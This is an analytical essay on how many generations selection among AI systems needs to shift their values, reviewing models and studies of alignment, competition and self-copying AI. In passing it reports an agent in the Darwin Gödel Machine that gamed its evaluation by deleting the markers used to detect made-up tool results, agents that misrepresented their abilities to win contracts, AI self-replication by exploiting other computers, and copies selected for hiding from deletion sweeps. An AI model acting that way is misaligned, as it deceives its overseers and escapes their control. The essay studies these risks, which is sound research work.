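Language models don't usually learn by exactly this rule. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely. The simplest method is the policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

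To compare the two rules, give each response its own score θᵢ and make its probability proportional to e^θᵢ. Exponential weights raises each score in proportion to uᵢ. The policy gradient changes it in proportion to xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), and the extra factor xᵢ means that a response the model rarely gives also improves slowly. With two responses whose rewards differ by g, the log-odds of the better one rise at the rate

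2x(1 − x)g

instead of g. The time needed to go from a probability x₀ to one half is then (L + sinh L)/g, where L is ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For g = 1:

| Starting probability | Exponential weights | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 units of time | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |

If the response starts out ten times rarer, exponential weights take 2.3 units longer, but the policy gradient takes about ten times as long. Under the policy gradient, a response that starts at 1% takes nearly half of the 54 units to reach 2%, so the average reward hardly changes for a long time and then climbs quickly. Progress slows again near the end, because x(1 − x) is also small when x is close to 1.

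The table assumes that training uses the exact gradient. In practice, a model learns only from the responses it produces. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million per response, a run with 100,000 responses has roughly a 10% chance of producing it at least once. A population may similarly have to wait for a useful mutation.

Real training can be faster than these figures suggest. Earlier training may already have made useful behaviour fairly common, and many methods rescale the updates. Responses in a real network also share weights, so reinforcing one can make another more likely. Even so, we can't infer how much selection has taken place from the number of updates alone.

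### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers choose the reward that plays the role of fitness in training, and they can change it halfway through or stop the run. The behaviour this reward favours becomes common during training, but it might do badly once models compete for users.

The reward for a response also need not depend on how common that response already is. A mathematics problem has the same answer however often the model gets it right, so the better response keeps its advantage as it spreads. The cycles and competing equilibria described in earlier sections arise when payoffs depend on what others do, which can happen when models train against one another.

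Like selection, training can't distinguish between motives that produce the same outputs, so even thousands of updates may not determine what a model would do in new situations.

### Selection, learning and search in one model

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast a population adapts through selection alone, with learning added, and with deliberate search as well. (Their study of humans and AI, mentioned in the last section, is a separate paper.)

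Individuals in the model choose between two actions, a and b. In each generation one of the actions succeeds for everybody. Those who chose it have m offspring each, and the others have none. If a succeeds with probability p, a lineage whose members choose a with probability f has an expected log growth of

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per generation. This is highest when f equals p. Always choosing the more promising action would be a mistake, because the whole lineage would die out the first time that action failed.

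Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and a lineage keeps choosing *a* 40% of the time. Its regret is then 0.081, so it grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Moving halfway, to 50%, cuts the regret to 0.020, about a quarter of its earlier value, because regret near the optimum is roughly proportional to the square of the distance.

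Lo and Zhao start with a small share q₀ of the population at the new optimum and the rest at the old one, then let the population adapt in three ways.

Under Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change their behaviour. The adapted lineage outgrows the other, with an average advantage Δ equal to the other lineage's regret, which is 0.081 here. When the adapted lineage's starting share q₀ is small, the time to adapt grows like ln(1/q₀)/Δ, so making that lineage ten times rarer at the start adds about 28 generations. If q₀ is zero, adaptation never happens, because the model has no mutation.

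Lamarckian evolution is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In this case, the maladapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap to the new optimum, and its offspring start from there. This puts an upper limit on the time to adapt that doesn't depend on q₀ and holds even if q₀ is zero.

Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning. The maladapted lineage generates n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best one. The agent chooses n.

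Lo and Zhao set q₀ to one in 10,000, λ to 0.1 and ρ to 0.5 for their numerical comparison. The table gives the average number of generations across 200,000 simulations.

| Regret still remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

After five generations, almost all of the regret remains under Darwinian evolution, about 35% under Lamarckian evolution, and typically about 2% under agent-directed evolution with one variant.

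Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. With these settings, even an unlimited number would need three generations to reach 1%, because no variant can close more than half the gap. More variants can also make each generation longer. If the agent has to test them one after another, a limited number is fastest in calendar time. If it can test them in parallel, extra variants add expense but not time. In September 2026, for example, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They shared findings, built on the promising ones, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. Ideas passed from one attempt to the next, with no need for a new model.

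### How far the numbers carry over

In the long run, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution only if learning is effective enough, with λ above 1 − e^(−Δ), or about 8% here. With λ at 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1% of its starting value, compared with 145 for selection alone. Slow learning delays adaptation in this case because the maladapted lineage improves just enough to avoid being replaced. By a rough calculation, the adapted lineage typically levels off at less than 1% of the population.

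λ also depends on what counts as a generation, which the model leaves open. Lo and Zhao describe it only as a "model or agent improvement cycle". If each training update closes 0.1% of the gap, a run of 5,000 updates closes 99.3%. The same process then has a λ of 0.001 if a generation is an update and 0.993 if it is a release. Users choosing among finished models are closer to the Darwinian case, where the models stay the same and only their shares change.

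The model also assumes, more questionably, that learning and every variant move behaviour in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain. Real attempts at improvement can make things worse. The model also represents behaviour as a single number, so there are no plateaus or other equilibria to get stuck at. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how well learning and search work, at least for hard problems.

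### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then move behaviour towards that target exactly as fast as they would towards the right one. Regret measured by the evaluator's standard falls to zero, but true regret settles at a positive value, and trying more variants only makes it reach that value sooner.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent was supposed to stop making up results from software tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up results.

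Selection can eventually correct the error in the model, because the adapted lineage still has the right behaviour and outgrows the other. But the correction is slowest when the target is nearly right. Suppose the optimum is 0.6 and the adapted lineage makes up one in 10,000 of the population once everyone else has reached the evaluator's target:

| Evaluator's target | True regret at that target | Generations until the adapted lineage is half the population |
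|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 457 |
| 0.58 | 0.0008 | About 11,000 |

A small error reduces growth only slightly, so selection against it is weak. That is reassuring if only lost growth matters, but an error that slightly reduces growth could still do large harm to people.

The correction also assumes that selection favours what the developers wanted. In the model, the right behaviour is by definition the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. Among real AI systems, the behaviour that attracts the most users or investment may differ from both the evaluator's target and the developers' intentions. If it does, selection would replace the evaluator's wrong target with a different wrong target.

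## How many generations do models of selection among AI systems need?

Several researchers have recently simulated selection among AI systems. In some simulations one type takes over within a few generations, and in others the population takes more than a thousand to approach the state that selection favours. The researchers also define a generation differently, from a single round of a tournament to months of training and deployment.

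### Alignment as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. The individuals under selection are copies of AI models, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Copies that share a policy form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting several months to a year. In each generation, a copy either spends all its resources on making more copies or spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned based purely on behaviour, so the term covers both intrinsic and instrumental cooperators.

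Helping people slightly slows an aligned lineage's growth in ordinary generations, so the lineage needs some offsetting advantage to survive competition. In the model, that advantage comes from shared failures. Copies in a lineage depend on the same weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once, and people then decide which ones to restore. If people favour copies that have helped them, an aligned lineage loses less in a failure.

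Suppose that failures happen in 5% of generations, helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, and after a failure people restore every copy that helped and no others. If f is the share of a lineage's copies that help, its expected log growth per generation is, apart from a constant,

0.05 ln f + 0.95 ln(1 − 0.1f).

Long-run growth is highest when f is 0.5, halfway between never helping and always helping. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure and then dies out, while one that always helps gives up more growth than it needs to for protection against failures.

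Selection between the surviving lineages is weak. The half-aligned lineage outgrows the fully aligned one by only 0.017 per generation, so if it starts a thousand times rarer, it needs about 410 generations to catch up. The half-aligned lineage's advantage over a lineage where 55% of copies help is 0.00025.

The insurance also loses value if people can't tell which copies helped, or if AI systems can repair themselves. And if all copies in a lineage act alike, the lineage can't insure itself by mixing the two behaviours, so selection favours either full alignment or none.

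### After control ends

Lo and Zhao also simulate a population that people control at first. It starts with 101 lineages of equal size, whose aligned shares range from 0% to 100%. For 40 generations, people reward helpful copies and cut the offspring from unhelpful actions by 30%. Then the rewards and penalties stop, and people only help with restoration after failures. Lo and Zhao ran 500 random sequences of failures in each of three settings, in which selection eventually favours aligned shares of 48%, 38% and 20%.

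Depending on the setting, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come within five percentage points of the favoured share. In all three settings, the aligned share still averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations after control ended. In one of them, the aligned share was moving towards 20%, which is below the one third that humans need in this example to avoid eventual decline.

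Control causes much of the delay. By a rough calculation with the figures from the insurance example, control favours the more aligned of two highly aligned lineages about six times as strongly as later conditions favour the less aligned one. Undoing the effect of 40 generations of control on those lineages would therefore take about 240 generations.

Selection seems much faster in another example from the same paper, where the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a fully self-directed one falls to about 8% of its initial value in 50 generations. In this example, helping reduces fitness by 5%, failures are rare, and people restore copies whether or not those copies have helped. Alignment therefore brings no benefit to offset the lost fitness, so the ratio falls by 5% in almost every generation, and 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077.

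Selection against alignment is stronger here than in the simulations, because people no longer favour helpful copies after a failure. But the 8% is also a ratio between two lineages, while the 87% is an average over a whole population. With only these two lineages, the same fall in the ratio has very different effects depending on the starting mix:

| Fully aligned share at the start | Share after 50 generations |
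|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 88% |

### Converting generations to years

Lo and Zhao's times would be extremely long at the pace of major model releases, and still long if a generation took only a week:

| AI generations | At six months each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 years | About a year |
| 600 | 300 years | 11.5 years |
| 2,200 | 1,100 years | 42 years |

The last column assumes that shortening a generation changes nothing else about it, which is unlikely. If shared failures happen about once in ten years, their probability is 5% per six-month generation but only 0.2% per one-week generation. With a 10% cost of helping and perfectly targeted restoration, the favoured aligned share would be 50% for six-month generations but about 2% for one-week generations. Lo and Zhao note that the favoured share depends on what counts as a generation.

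Most of their other results assume that AI behaviour is always at the favoured level. For example, in one set of 1,000 simulations where the human and AI populations affect each other's growth, alignment reached the level humans need within ten human generations in 52% of runs. But if there are 50 AI generations in each human one, the adjustment times above amount to 12 to 45 human generations. Those times are for different settings, but they make the 52% hard to rely on. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that slow adjustment could change the outcome when everything else is changing too.

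### Quick extinctions and slow corrections

Extreme behaviour can disappear much sooner. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an AI agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only one choice succeeds in each generation, as in Lo and Zhao's model of learning and search, but here people decide which. If they reward the task in 80% of generations, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one in which 80% of copies choose the task.

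A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time people reward conduct, which takes five generations on average. Lineages that make smaller mistakes last much longer. If 75% of a lineage's copies choose the task, its growth rate per generation is 0.007 lower than the best lineage's. Its size relative to the best lineage falls about 3% in five generations and takes about 100 generations to halve.

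Over a few generations, luck can matter more than long-run growth. There is a 33% chance that people reward the task five times in a row, and if they do, the lineage that always chooses the task triples in size relative to the one with the best long-run strategy.

Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn from experience which choice people reward, a process they call socialization. They find that the time needed to reverse socialization grows in proportion to the agent's experience. Suppose an agent counts the rewards for each choice, starting from one, and makes each choice with probability proportional to its count. If people have rewarded conduct 100 times, the agent becomes equally likely to choose conduct or the task after 100 experiences in a test environment that rewards only the task. If they have rewarded conduct 1,000 times, this takes 1,000 experiences.

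The agent starts breaking the rule well before that. After the first 100 rewards for conduct, 25 experiences in the test environment make it choose the task 20% of the time. If it remembers only its latest 50 experiences, those 25 make it choose the task half the time. Because these are experiences rather than new models, a single training run could contain all of them.

### When selection acts on a test score

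*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models selection through alignment tests. Each simulated AI model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has an effect on the test score and a true value to the world. The correlation between the two, ρ, represents how well the test measures true value. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(β × score), so a larger β means stronger selection.

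Under the log-odds rule, the selection advantage is β times the difference in scores. A model that scores 0.1 higher than the rest needs 46 generations to grow from 1% to 50% of the population when β is 1, and three when β is 15. Eicher reports that populations with β at 15 became fixed "almost instantly".

The strength of selection, β, had little effect on the final average true value, which was between 0.17 and 0.23 for all values of β in the first set of simulations. When Eicher varied the correlation ρ instead, this average rose from about −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. The share of deceptive beliefs (those that raise the test score but have negative true value) rose from about 25% to 35% over the simulation when there was no correlation, and there were none when the correlation was perfect.

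These populations settled quickly partly because selection could act only on the models present at the start. In a later version, where many of the available beliefs were deceptive, Eicher added mutation. With β at 15, mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher found that changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when used on its own. Improving the correlation over time reduced deception, but its effect on true value was less certain. Combining both changes with mutation clearly improved true value and reduced deception more, without lowering test scores. So the test matters most here, even when selection takes only a few generations.

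### What 2,000 generations leave out

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates people choosing AI assistants. Each of 512 users has an assistant from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and tells it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The assistants play games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In every generation, each user looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and instruction, which is more likely if that user earned more. Users also occasionally change their model or instruction at random.

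Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100 generations across 100 runs. When the assistants played in groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants, depending on the game. In groups of four, between 44% and 82% did.

These end states don't show what happened in the first few generations, but we can estimate that roughly from the copying rule. In one of the games, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pot that the game doubles and shares equally. In groups of 64, an assistant that always keeps its unit out-earns one that always contributes by about a third of the possible range of payoffs. Under the copying rule, this gives the selfish assistant a selection advantage of about 0.16. If half of the users start with each kind, selfish assistants reach about 70% after five generations and 90% after 13.

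Most assistants in the study respond to what others do, so real payoff gaps would often be smaller. With a gap one tenth as large, selfish assistants would make up only 52% of the population after five generations and would take about 130 generations to reach 90%. Either path could lead to the same end state after 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues say their analysis describes the attractors and "not the timescale" for reaching them.

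The end states also depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs. In the contribution game with groups of 64, 11% of users ended with group-minded assistants under the main setting. The share was 23% when users were a quarter as sensitive to payoffs and 4% when they were four times as sensitive.

### Experiments with real models

Two studies report what happened between the first and last generations. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) held tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and well-known simple strategies. Most tournaments started with two copies each of 12 strategies and lasted five generations. The researchers deliberately made selection strong by multiplying the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average.

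In a tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Google's Gemini went from two of the 24 places to 17 in three updates. On average, the ratio of its places to all others tripled with each update. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% and died out after two updates. A tournament with the same models but a 25% chance of ending produced no change.

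Rounding may explain why that second result looks like an equilibrium. The rules round the number of copies of each strategy to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore needs a score about 12% above average to gain a third, and smaller advantages disappear in every generation instead of accumulating. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so chance could account for some of the differences.

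Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let the instructions given to AI agents evolve. Twenty agents, all using the same Claude model, each answered one multiplication problem per round for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's instructions by varying those of one of the five most profitable agents.

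In the market that penalised errors, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over the 25 rounds. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The agents didn't know the rules of their market and got no feedback, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour strategically.

This took very few agent lifetimes. The first market replaced about 0.74 agents per round and the second about two, so total replacements over the experiment were about equal to the population in the first market and two and a half times the population in the second. Selection was severe, since three wrong answers at the start were enough to bankrupt an agent in the first market. In eight of the second market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

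Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without selection, in which they replaced two random agents per round. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude's rewriting may itself have favoured accuracy. Accuracy in the market that punished errors ended significantly higher than in the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues mention the same problem in a study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. In each of the study's ten generations, the better-performing half of the agents survived and advised their successors. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o, but without a control, it's unclear how much of either change came from selection.

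### Why the times differ

| Study | One generation | Starting mix | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | A training and deployment cycle | 101 lineages after 40 generations of control | Mostly weak once control ends | 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the favoured share |
| Brennan and colleagues | A round of copying | One or more lineages with fixed or learned behaviour | Copies without a reward leave no descendants | Five generations on average until a task-only lineage dies out, in the 80% example |
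| Eicher | A round of testing and copying | Models with randomly drawn beliefs | Weak to very strong | Almost immediate fixation under strong selection |
| Willis and colleagues | A round in which users may copy each other | Users with different models and instructions | Moderate in the main runs | Mostly selfish assistants in large groups, after 2,000 generations |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | One of a tournament's five phases, in which every agent plays every other | Usually two copies of each strategy | Strong, but rounding removes small advantages | From no change to 17 of 24 places in three updates |
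| Pilgrim and colleagues | Replacement of agents over 25 rounds | 20 variations on one set of instructions | Bankruptcy, with parents from the top five | Accuracy of 94% or 10% after one to two and a half turnovers |

The strength of selection explains much of the difference, and it can't be inferred from the favoured state alone. If both the probability of failure and the cost of helping in the insurance example were five times as high, selection would still favour an aligned share of 50%. But a half-aligned lineage that started out a thousand times rarer than the fully aligned one would catch up in about 53 generations instead of 410.

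The starting mix affects how many generations are needed because a rare type takes time to spread and a missing one can't spread at all. New variants can shorten the wait for a missing type, as they probably did when Claude rewrote the agents' instructions. Learning can remove the dependence on a rare type, as in Lo and Zhao's comparison of selection, learning and search. The number of generations also depends on the endpoint chosen. Lo and Zhao waited for a population average to come within five percentage points of its final value, which takes much longer than eliminating the worst type.

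Nobody has measured these parameters for AI systems in ordinary use. Pilgrim and colleagues observed real models, but in a market whose prices they set. Eicher varied β and ρ without estimating either from real tests, and Willis and colleagues used a standard value for how strongly users respond to payoffs.

Lo and Zhao say they know of no record of shared failures from which to estimate the failure probability in their model. They instead drew parameters at random from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems couldn't repair themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment for humans in 2.4% of the draws. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the share rose to 99.7%.

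## Can arguments from selection to AI values work over a few generations?

Some arguments about AI values depend on selection reaching an equilibrium. Others depend only on the direction of change. For example, if selfish systems spread faster than helpful ones, they will be more common next year, whatever happens after that. Selection can produce such a shift in a single generation, so these arguments are more likely to work over a few generations. Many published arguments combine the two kinds.

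### Competition and selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the best-known case that competition will produce selfish AI. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since companies adapt models to different tasks, build new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything, and one that takes over somebody's job often is.

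In one illustration, a company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally outperform the first, and competitors will copy it.

The claim that such constraints will weaken only requires selection to push in that direction. But Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, which requires selection to change the population a lot. This change may be slow, because Hendrycks accepts that an AI willing to break the law may not do so often. The instrumental cooperators discussed earlier also gained only from rare chances to cheat, and they needed about 4,600 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population.

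Hendrycks also takes an equilibrium argument from Maynard Smith, that universal altruism isn't evolutionarily stable because selfish individuals can invade. This shows that a rare selfish type would spread, but not how fast or how far. In the Hawk–Dove game used earlier, hawks can invade a population of doves, but they stop spreading when they make up half of it.

According to Hendrycks, once the three conditions hold, only the intensity of selection is in question. Over five generations, though, the outcome depends almost entirely on that intensity. A type that starts at 50% of the population reaches 51.2% if it grows 1% faster than its rivals each generation, and 97% if it grows twice as fast.

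### Repeated interaction and cooperative AI

Repeated interaction can favour cooperation instead, through what biologists call direct reciprocity. If two parties expect to meet again, one that cheats can lose the other's help later, so those who cooperate with cooperators may do better than those who always cheat.

Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. The expected payoffs for a whole match are:

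| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 9 |
| **Defector** | 13 | 10 |

This is a stag hunt. Reciprocators do better than defectors when they make up more than one eighteenth (about 5.6%) of the population. With no background payoff, they go from 50% to 97% in five generations, but if they start at 1% they fall to about 0.65%. If each round has only a 50% chance of leading to another, they need to start above 50% to spread.

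The argument from repetition can therefore predict the direction of change, and sometimes that the change will be fast, but only if the starting mix of strategies is known. It also predicts cooperative behaviour rather than cooperative values, since the cooperation may be purely instrumental.

Hendrycks objects that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might likewise cooperate only with one another. The objection is plausible for AIs that no longer need people, but weaker for the next few model families, whose developers will still need customers.

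*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason to expect compliant AI, one that doesn't depend on repetition. People select AI for being useful, so it should become submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. The danger is then that chatbots confirm people's unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs. This is again a claim about the direction of change. Hendrycks partly agrees, listing apparent usefulness and sycophancy among the traits that competition could favour.

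### Breeding AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. His three conditions cover breeding by humans as well as selection in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness comes from selection in the wild, where nobody decides which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. People currently decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated. They don't think domestication makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could design AI weapons.

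Hendrycks anticipated the objection, arguing that competition limits what developers can choose because a company that selects against selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

The log-odds rule is the same whether a predator, a breeder or a customer does the selecting. The dispute is about which traits make a system spread, and general facts about evolution can't settle that. Human choice can also make selection much faster, as in Haldane's example of a breeder who removes a dominant trait in one generation.

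Breeders can also get traits they didn't choose. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized agents for text, accuracy fell too. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with the amount of text at 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the control without selection, so it came from the underlying model. Companies that choose AI systems for their low cost could change other traits in the same way.

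The reassuring version of the argument can also require many generations. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us" to take over, generation after generation. A system that grows 1% faster per generation than its rivals needs about 460 generations to go from 1% to half of the population.

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, cites aviation as a competitive industry that became safer because its customers demanded safety. Hendrycks uses aviation to argue for regulation, and says its rules are "written in blood" because they followed accidents. Hendrycks reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Whichever explanation is right, an improvement that takes decades and depends on accidents gives only limited reassurance about the next few AI releases.

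In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for less verbal argument and for a formal model with two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first. The second is that people can give AIs contracts, as an employer does with a worker. A contract might get the best possible work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk, but an AI that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If an AI shirks altogether, people may stop investing in it.

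Some of the simulations in the previous section make some form of the first assumption. They also show that it is ambiguous, because an assistant can please its own user by being selfish towards everyone else. When simulated users copied others who earned more, most users in large groups ended up with selfish assistants. Contracts could work faster than selection, since they can change what an AI does without one type of AI replacing another.

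### When AI systems copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision, or "went feral". Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think this is a serious prospect. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces the summary of their 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment.

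They also doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers select animals and crops for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now far surpass human players and are no harder to control. That is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose chess moves.

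Another of their objections is that many people can copy and modify openly available models, and some will select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders. These breeders may cause harm, but their different aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

Boudry also claims that a desire for dominance has to come either from direct programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". That number is hard to justify without knowing the strength of selection and the starting mix of traits. Boudry points out that language models already produce deceptive text in contexts that call for it, because they learned from human writing. If so, selection would only have to make more common a behavior that already exists.

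Attempts to eliminate self-copying AI could select strongly for copies that survive them. Müller and colleagues compare these attempts to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Suppose each sweep of a network deletes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a rare type that hides better, and the survivors then multiply equally fast. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of better hiders to ordinary copies by five, so the better hiders go from one in a million to more than half of all copies in nine sweeps. This argument works over a few generations and doesn't require the population to reach equilibrium, but it assumes that better hiders exist and that the sweeps are incomplete.

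It also needs AI systems that can copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments where AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They write that these abilities didn't come from evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that people shouldn't wait for certainty before acting when the possible damage includes the collapse of society. This principle is a reason to prevent uncontrolled copying, but it doesn't help predict which values would spread or how quickly.

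Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Such measurements would also help forecasters, since an AI generation could be a release with a breeder but a single act of copying in an ecosystem.

### Could AI reach equilibrium anyway?

AI populations may evolve faster than the slow populations in earlier sections, for instance because selection on them might be very strong. But an equilibrium computed for all possible strategies would still give the wrong prediction of AI values if the better strategies were missing from the population. Strong selection quickly spreads the best of the available strategies, which may be far from an ESS. In the market that charged for text, the largest founding lineage ended up with an average of 93%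 of the population, but all the agents used variations on the same initial instructions.

Training also contains many rounds of selection. Hendrycks writes that the number of generations matters rather than absolute time, and that several AI generations could fit into minutes. But an argument from selection has to count generations in the same process that sets the payoffs. Training updates don't test what wins customers, so they can't be counted as rounds of market selection. An AI might rewrite itself in minutes, but finding out whether the new version sells or leads to a lawsuit against its owner could still take months.

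Developers can bring market pressure into training by rewarding what customers like. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study by Batu El and James Zou in which models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also showed more harmful behaviour. Changes like this may take only one model generation. AI could also get better at improving itself. Lo and Zhao leave this out of their comparison of selection, learning and search, but expect that it could speed up adaptation further and make it harder to monitor, particularly if the evaluation is flawed.

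Advanced AI systems might reach an equilibrium by reasoning instead of selection, like the players in traditional game theory, who are assumed to work one out and adopt it at once. The systems would have to know the payoffs and expect others to reach the same conclusion. In a game with more than one equilibrium, such as a stag hunt, they would also have to expect the same one. But even an AI that knew which values would spread would have no reason to adopt them unless it already wanted to spread or had another goal that spreading would serve.

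Boudry and Friederich raise a similar problem for the idea that a selfish AI would hide its motives to pass selection. They agree that it might, but argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the idea doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. They set aside the argument that an AI would seek power as a means to some other goal, because it doesn't depend on natural selection.

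Agents can also adopt a profitable behaviour without changing what they ultimately want. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so, and this change didn't require any agent to replace another. Developers or governments could also prevent a predicted equilibrium if they foresee a bad outcome and change the payoffs.

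Finally, selection may have a long time to act, and payoffs wouldn't have to stay fixed throughout as long as a trait's advantage usually had the same sign. If a trait has an average advantage of 0.02 per model family, its share rises from 50% to only 52.5% in five families, but reaches 99% after about 230. This seems a fair defence of evolutionary reasoning about the distant future for any trait whose advantage lasts, but it doesn't make the eventual outcome a good forecast for the fifth family.

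### The Price equation

A forecast for a few generations can start from what is happening now instead of from an equilibrium. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. If zᵢ is the trait of type i and wᵢ is its growth factor over one generation, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Bars and E stand for averages weighted by each type's current share. The first term is the effect of selection, and it is negative if types with less of the trait grow faster. The second is the effect of changes within each type, with more weight on types that grow faster.

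Suppose three AI models share a market, and the trait is how often each tells the truth when lying would be advantageous. One generation is one release cycle.

| Model | Share of users | Trait | Growth factor | Share after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 43% |
| **B** | 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 31% |
| **C** | 20% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 26% |

The average growth factor w̄ is 1.16, average honesty z̄ is 0.66, and the average of w times z is 0.736. The covariance is therefore 0.736 − 1.16 × 0.66, or −0.0296. Dividing by 1.16 gives −0.026, so selection alone lowers average honesty from 0.66 to 0.634.

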